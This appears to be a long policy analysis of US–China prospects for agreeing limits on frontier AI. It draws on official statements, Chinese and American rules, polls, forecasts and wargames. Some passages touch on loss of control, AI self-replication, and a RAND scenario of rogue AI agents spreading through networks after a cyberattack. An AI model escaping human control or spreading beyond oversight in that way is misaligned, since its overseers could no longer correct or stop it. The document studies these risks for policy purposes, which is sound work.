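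Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two governments can agree on. He told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. The outcome in Shenzhen has not really disproved him. The military understanding covers more than the Lima sentence but is less firm, because only the Lima sentence appears in both governments' accounts.

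McGuire's judgement applies to the current relationship, and the record gives some reason to expect modest progress. In February 2026 both governments refused to sign a declaration about human responsibility for AI weapons, and nine months later their leaders were apparently willing to agree on something similar in private. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They could put Bessent's sentence in writing there, or publish a list of incidents each side must report. Either would be a small concession, so refusing both would suggest that McGuire is right.

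## Why each government might accept or refuse a limit

Chinese officials warn more often than American ones that AI could escape human control, yet both governments want their companies to build stronger systems. A government gives up almost nothing by issuing warnings, so its laws, its spending and the advantages it sacrifices are better evidence of what it would accept in a treaty.

### China's warnings and its binding rules

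China's fullest official account of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national committee for cybersecurity standards released in September 2024 to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative (DLA Piper, *China releases AI safety governance framework*, 2024). The committee revised it a year later and added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control (China Daily, 2025). Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the framework now aims to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability. China's internet regulator published his commentary on its website, so officials at least find the idea acceptable.

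*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the revised framework as a guide to what technical experts and policy advisers in China think. These people can influence later rules, but companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

China's diplomatic texts don't bind it either. Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 that calls for risk testing and for countries to share information about threats. That September, Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that AI must remain under human control and that terrorists might exploit it, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. An incident channel fits this position, which may help explain why Beijing agreed to one.

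China's binding rules deal mainly with other dangers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow government rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the safety of these services, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, and most of it concerns training data and illegal or politically unwanted content.

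These rules are good evidence that Beijing can make developers test a model before release. However, the 2023 rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they probably would not cover an accident like the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. If the Chinese government were seriously worried about loss of control, it could close this gap without an international agreement.

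Chinese companies have made voluntary promises as well. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments that included testing their models for dangers. They have published few test results since. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had released any safety evaluation results by 2025, and that none had released results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these companies, but SemiAnalysis found a similar pattern.

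Some Chinese scientists go much further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, prominent researchers from China and the West, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This is close to the limit on the speed of self-improvement that Amodei now wants in American law. The scientists cannot commit China, but a Chinese official who wanted such a rule could cite their statement rather than present the rule as an American idea.

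### What a limit would cost China

Xi's Politburo speech of April 2025 contains both sides of Chinese policy. He told officials to face up to the gap in AI and asked for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies.

A halt would conflict less with China's industrial policy than the scale of its spending suggests. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, but much of the government's "AI+" initiative is about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. They could keep adopting existing models while developers stopped training stronger ones. The investment in chips is harder to reconcile with a treaty, because Beijing is paying for independence from American suppliers. Gan's model suggests a long pause would need a joint cap on chip production, and that might leave China dependent on those suppliers.

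Sources disagree about how closely China's AI companies are tied to its army. Anthropic says the Chinese army has bought commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Cairo Review argued in mid-2025 that the companies behind China's most advanced models were civilian and had few or no links to the army. Both could be right, since an army can download an open-weight model without its developer's help. Either way, Chinese commanders benefit when civilian models improve, so they have a reason to oppose a halt, as American commanders do.

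### How Beijing answered the calls for a slowdown

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Chinese officials objected mostly to what he said about China. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo said all parties should work together on AI, but he neither rejected nor offered a joint limit.

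The Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" was more specific. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the three measures that the newspaper attacked:

- banning sales to China of powerful chips and the machines that make them;
- pursuing Chinese developers for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one;
- tightening security at American AI companies so that nobody can steal their models' parameters.

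All three would widen the American lead, and none would limit the pace of development. The editorial also claimed that shutting China out would increase the risk that somebody loses control of AI. This suggests that Beijing objects to the terms on which Amodei wants to slow down, not to slowing down itself, though an editorial in a state newspaper is weak evidence of the government's negotiating position.

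The Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China first and negotiate later. The newspaper chose the word "containment", but it described the order about right. Anthropic's May paper openly proposes to secure a large lead and argues that talks would then go better.

China Daily, another state newspaper, claimed that the American companies wanted to slow China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper also said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. It described the planned dialogue as an opportunity to do so.

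Speaking to KPBS, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to the best chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Washington has not given a clear answer. The two countries could still test models together under export controls, but China would find a limit on the pace of AI development much harder to accept, because it would be promising to slow down while the United States was already using those controls to slow it.

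### What Washington wants

On 13 September President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The next day he described efforts to make his government slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports.

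These remarks contain two different objections. The first is that China will overtake the United States, which is mainly an objection to a unilateral pause. The second is that winning is what matters, in which case even an equal limit is a loss for the country that expects to win. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson raised the first objection, saying the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. He also said that companies could regulate themselves. Bessent's position is closer to the second objection. ABC Color reports that he warned nothing else will matter if Beijing takes the lead.

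In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that partnering with authoritarian regimes is never worth it in the long term, according to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*. A negotiator from the Trump administration would have to explain at home why an AI agreement was an exception.

American domestic policy is no stronger evidence of caution than Chinese policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. But the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 is a move toward caution, and Amodei notes that it advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed.

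The nearest American equivalent of China's binding rules is a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law therefore covers unreleased models more fully than China's rules do, though the Chinese government has more power than California to stop a release.

Congresswoman Ansari is one of the few members of Congress to call for a pause on advanced AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on new data centres, partly because of jobs and electricity prices. His proposal would slow American developers whatever China did. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, suggests that a public backlash might produce broad bans of this kind and favours preparing targeted rules first.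 A backlash could make American leaders keener on a deal, because they would want China to accept the same limits that voters were demanding at home. But it would not quickly produce a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### The argument for keeping a lead

Anthropic's paper makes the fullest case for putting a lead in AI first. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do much of that work. A government could also start using a model's new military abilities within weeks. AI would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would spread to other fields.

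The paper also argues, as some of the game theorists do, that a close race makes developers less careful. It adds that such a race makes governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic believes Washington might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened export controls and stopped distillation.

That lead would also allow a slowdown. Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). ChinaTalk puts the current lead at six to seven months, which is less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks safety researchers need. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give them that time without any agreement with China.

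Fist and colleagues want the United States to have a longer lead over China in AI, both to gain time for managing risks and to increase American leverage in negotiations. But using the lead for safety work would shrink it. If American companies used all of it, Chinese developers would catch up and the leverage would be gone. Washington could keep some leverage only by choosing a shorter slowdown, which would leave less time for safety work.

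Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the value of a lead more than he demonstrates it. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones. Bauschard argues that an advantage matters if it lets one side do something that the other cannot counter, on a large scale and for long enough to use it. A higher score on a test of general ability does not show any of this. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's warnings, because one part of the essay describes AI systems that might escape human control and another treats them as obedient Chinese weapons.

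Anthropic has one example that meets Bauschard's standard. Its Mythos Preview model can find unknown software flaws and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. The example shows that a lead of a few months in one field can be dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world.

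The same example is also frightening from Beijing's point of view, because the United States did get there first. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that "the other side has suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, warned in a September essay that certain countries and organisations could now find weaknesses rapidly and on a large scale, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. Every argument that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States can also be made in Beijing about an American lead, so China will not see that lead as a safe starting point for talks.

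Scholars have not settled how much a lead in AI would be worth. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) debates whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. If it overturned the balance, each government would have a strong reason to race and to distrust any limit. If it mainly armed small groups, Washington and Beijing would share an interest in restricting what others can get, and a lead over the other would matter much less.

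### Whether a large lead helps negotiations

Anthropic claims that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage in capability. The size of the lead may hardly matter for agreements that require only small concessions, such as an incident channel. For a pace limit or a halt, most of the historical evidence is against the claim. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had the bomb, and the two countries began talks on limiting strategic arms in 1969, when Soviet forces were approaching parity. China, which has a smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States, has also refused nuclear limits.

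The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is a better precedent for Anthropic's position. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to ban the whole class, but the United States gave up its own missiles in return. An advantage in AI would work the same way only if Washington were willing to trade some of it away, and Amodei wants to keep the export controls throughout.

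Amodei's language may be an obstacle too. In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that nobody should expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat. Falcucci accepts that Amodei's assessment may be right and that export controls may be sound, but he would rather begin with what both countries stand to lose.

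The objection is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. As Falcucci acknowledges, the study was about the public, not leaders. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed the missile treaty with it in 1987. Beijing agreed to the incident channel less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Hostile words probably do most harm when they match hostile policy. Chinese officials could more easily overlook the phrase "grave danger" if the same essay did not also call for tighter chip controls.

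Amodei prefers to start with democracies, and in an essay from June he proposed that they coordinate their regulation, share chips with trusted partners and restrict access for adversaries. Ryan (2026) objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that this group could not verify what happens outside its borders, where some of the danger lies. He adds that countries that had no part in writing the rules, including poorer ones badly protected against cyberattacks and epidemics, would have little reason to think them legitimate. He points out that governments designed the nuclear inspection system for rivals as well as friends, and he wants the United Nations to begin work on verifying limits on frontier AI.

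Ryan's point about verification is stronger, because an agreement among democracies would not give anyone the right to enter a Chinese data centre. But a coalition could develop tests and inspection methods that a wider agreement later adopted, provided that China could change them before signing. Ryan's own approach faces an obstacle because Trump opposes global regulation of AI. A bilateral agreement would avoid that dispute, although other countries might find it no more legitimate than a coalition.

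### Good faith, delay or both

Some Americans suspect that Beijing talks about safety to slow American companies down while Chinese ones catch up, and some Chinese commentators think much the same of the Americans. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi interviewed, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

Chinese warnings express two fears that lead to different policies. The scientists at the Beijing meeting feared losing control of AI itself. A government with that fear gains from a limit on every developer, including its own. Chen mainly worries about AI in the hands of "hostile forces", and KPBS quotes him calling it a threat to China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". A limit on American developers would relieve that worry, but so would a stronger Chinese AI industry.

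Talks alone give China little extra time. Chinese developers catch up faster only if American ones slow down, and Washington doesn't have to slow down until it has an agreement it can verify. Beijing might still drag out negotiations if it expected its chip production to improve. But it apparently values independence from American technology more than catching up quickly, since otherwise it would presumably have let in the H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong.

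Actions that require a government to give something up would be better evidence of its motives than any speech. The table applies the same tests to both countries.

| What a government afraid of losing control would probably do | China so far | United States so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bind its own developers before they release a model | Binding rules for public services; only guidance on loss of control | No general federal duty; California has rules on risks from internal use |
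| Accept limits where it is the stronger country | Draft licences for exporting strong models, apparently meant mainly to protect intellectual property | No offer to limit compute or closed models |
| Let the other side's inspectors into its laboratories | No public offer | No public offer |
| Make its own AI accidents known | Companies report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, not to the public | OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their own incidents; no general federal duty to do so |

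Neither government has acted as though losing control of AI were its main worry, but the Chinese warnings may still be sincere. Beijing probably has both safety and competitive motives, held by people in different parts of the state. A standards committee can fear loss of control while the army and the economic planners want stronger models, and a leader can agree with all of them.

Beijing's first demands would help reveal its motives. If it mainly wanted time, it would probably demand chips or American restraint first and leave inspections until later. If it mainly feared AI, it would want inspections early, because it could not otherwise know that American developers had become more careful. Each country's negotiators could also watch for undeclared data centres that the other was building.

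Washington could test these motives by proposing a limit that would hurt China more than the United States, such as a ban on publishing open-weight models that can help to make biological weapons. If China accepted, that would be strong evidence of good faith. Refusal would be weaker evidence of bad faith, because a government that sincerely feared AI could still object to giving up more than its rival. A fairer agreement would have each country accept a limit where it is stronger, with China restricting open-weight releases and the United States capping its largest training runs.

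## Polls, forecasts and simulated crises

An agreement on mutual limits would need leaders who could defend it at home. American voters seem more willing than their president to slow AI down, but their answers depend heavily on the alternative a pollster offers. Evidence about Chinese opinion is very limited.

### American support for slowing down

In an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a little under half said the same about competing with China.

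This concern is older than the incidents of 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 per cent of 1,001 voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Its questions differ too much from those in later polls to show whether concern has grown or shrunk.

People who want slower development may still oppose a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, a few days after Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A limit on the pace of development could satisfy both wishes only if it kept the United States ahead, which Beijing would resist.

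The best evidence on wording comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June by the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI. The institute recruited people through online panels that anyone can join and made them choose between pairs of policies. The ban it offered was temporary and would forbid systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

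| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78 to 8 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | Ban, 63 to 17 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | Standards, 66 to 21 per cent | 13 per cent |

Support for a ban was therefore either 63 or 21 per cent, depending on the alternatives offered. Support for a ban on local data centres likewise fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with safety rules. In both cases, many voters seem to have chosen the ban mainly to avoid having no rules.

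In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Respondents could support this apparent call for a conditional halt without giving anything up, so the forced choices are a better guide. They suggest that American voters would prefer development rules to a halt.

Voters were less enthusiastic about working with other countries. 55 per cent supported coordinating safety standards with allies and 26 per cent opposed it, and support for an agreement with China would probably be lower.

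### When the question mentions China

Pollsters have mostly asked Americans whether they would accept rules that might lose them the lead in AI. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters this in early April. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. But in the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI development.

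In a Fox News poll that offered a similar choice, eight in ten registered voters wanted careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The majority may be this large because "careful" is an easy word to support.

In the worked game, a government that pauses alone gets the worst payoff. Voters who would rather lose the lead than leave AI unregulated rank the outcomes differently, and a government that shared their ranking would not always race when its rival did. But these voters were choosing stricter rules, which might slow American companies only a little, so their answers are weak evidence that they would support a unilateral pause.

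In a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, which the AI Policy Institute shared with TIME, 50 per cent wanted the United States to use its lead in AI to restrain every country's AI development, including its own. Another 23 per cent wanted it to race China. The first option resembles MIRI's coalition, but the poll question left out what China would want in return.

None of these polls compares support for a pause that China joins with support for one that it refuses. Pollsters could measure the difference by telling a random half of their sample that China had signed and would admit inspectors.

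The closest substitute is a University of Maryland survey about a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. People judged arguments for and against the treaty before giving their own view. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the opposing arguments convincing, including that limits on America and its allies could help enemies who used such weapons. Even so, 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for a ban on developing the weapons and an international agency to enforce it. Public support for an AI treaty with inspectors might survive the same objection, although civilians would give up more under a halt than under a ban on autonomous weapons.

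Many Americans also have a mistaken idea of who is ahead. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in late June, only 17 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats thought that the United States was more advanced in AI than China, and more people in each party thought that China was ahead. Estimates of chips and models suggest that the United States leads. A voter who believes that China leads might reject a joint halt, as Beijing might, because it would seem to make the rival's lead permanent.

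Many Americans also distrust China. In a May survey of 1,000 people by the conservative group American Compass (2026), 70 per cent agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its army, so helping one can help the other. The other 30 per cent thought Americans could do business with the companies while avoiding the army. Respondents could choose only between these two statements, but the result suggests that an American president would struggle to defend an agreement that inspected Chinese companies and exempted military data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 5 per cent of Americans expect AI to improve relations with China.

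Leaders' language might make this distrust worse. Falcucci mentioned a study that supports this idea in his letter to The Straits Times, but he did not name it, and one unnamed study is little evidence about AI agreements. If the effect is real, a poll that described China as a threat before asking about a treaty would underestimate support for the treaty.

### Opinion in China

Chinese support for an AI pause or treaty is largely unknown. The nearest figure comes from a 2023 KPMG study in 17 countries. In China, 86 per cent of respondents had confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent in the United States.

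Some Chinese respondents may have been afraid to criticise their government to a stranger. But confidence was also high, at 70 per cent, in India, where people can vote the government out, so fear probably does not explain the whole difference. The Chinese figure suggests that citizens there would accept a limit if their leaders chose one. It does not show whether they want a limit, and Xi could sign or refuse a treaty without asking them.

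### Forecasts of an agreement

Forecasters think an agreement is unlikely, regardless of what voters would accept. Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' predictions. The table gives four of its forecasts about international AI agreements, with the terms each question used.

| Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China "reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development" before 2029 | June 2026 | 144 | 9 per cent |
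| At least three G7 countries take part in a new international organisation focused on AI safety before 2029 | July 2026 | 86 | 35 per cent |
| The US and China are party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" | August 2025 | 22 | About 17 per cent by 2030, 26 per cent by 2035 |
| The US and China have signed such a treaty | January 2025 | 19 | 35 per cent by 2030, 59 per cent by 2035 |

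The 9 per cent forecast is the most relevant, since it covers a pace limit or a halt. Metaculus users gave a chance more than twice as high, 23 per cent, that the American government would take control of an AI company or project before 2029. They made these forecasts after the May agreement to start a dialogue, but before the attack on Hugging Face, the agreement on an incident channel and Trump's rejection of a slowdown. Some of these later events make a limit or halt more likely and others make it less likely, so 9 per cent may be too high or too low for December.

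The treaty forecasts show how much a question's wording matters. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asked whether the US and China would sign a treaty, while Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asked whether they would be party to one. Being a party is harder than signing. Both countries signed the nuclear test ban, for example, but neither has ratified it. The wording may not explain the whole drop from 35 to 17 per cent, since the forecasts are seven months apart. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* also lists only 22 people for the later one, so a few new participants could have changed the result.

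The word "monitors" also broadens the treaty question. A treaty that let inspectors monitor frontier developers without slowing them might count, but the incident channel would not, because it is not a treaty and does not cover development.

Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* has a higher probability partly because neither the United States nor China would have to join. Users cite American opposition to international oversight as a reason for doubt, but say AI disasters could force governments to cooperate. These forecasts fit the diplomatic record, since Washington and Beijing took more than two years after their first formal talks to agree on an incident channel.

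### Games with a Chinese team

Intelligence Rising is a board game about an AI race. Four teams typically play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years.

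Players reached international agreements but often had trouble making them last. Companies tended to race, and teams commonly used cyberattacks to spy on one another. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The organisers noticed these patterns in games, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often real governments would agree.

The games support some of the game theory. In the formal models of RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, countries compete by default, but shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control can make cooperation possible. Repeated dealings make the competition worse in these models, whereas Gan suggests that governments may cooperate more easily if they expect to meet again. Players struggled to keep agreements, which fits RAND's result slightly better, but a five-hour game is a weak test of a long relationship.

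The games fit less well with models in which the winner gains everything, because several teams often reached very powerful AI at about the same time. If governments expected this, they would see less value in a small lead and might agree to a joint pause more easily, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. A government that expected to lose might still use force, as Axios reports that countries that fall behind in the game sometimes do.

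The result can depend considerably on who plays China. In one game of Intelligence Rising, an experienced player controlling China put large resources into secret moves from early on. After a different exercise, a participant thought China had been too cautious and might have done better by pressing for a deal early. Chinese officials are not known to have played China in any of these games, so a successful deal may reflect what Western players think Beijing should want.

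Organisers can also make the agreement a premise of the exercise. The AI Futures Project has run an exercise similar to Plan A, in which an unusually worried and competent American leadership arranges an international pause. Such an exercise can test how a pause might work, but it cannot show that the two governments would agree to one.

### A crisis with nobody playing China

RAND has used exercises on advanced AI to examine what the American government would do in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour scenario, each with a different group of ten to sixteen people playing the president's senior security advisers. Nobody played China, so the exercise cannot show whether the two governments would reach an agreement.

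The players faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading through computer networks worldwide. The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and those for a Chinese attack were incompatible with those for a rogue AI.

This is a good argument for the incident channel, because a quick and credible warning could stop a government from retaliating against the wrong enemy. But RAND's players worried that their own government lacked the skills to analyse an attack by AI quickly and would depend on AI companies and network owners for information. Triolo's proposal that companies report serious incidents to their governments would address part of this problem. American and Chinese officials could also play RAND's scenario together to learn what evidence each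 side would need to believe the other's warning.
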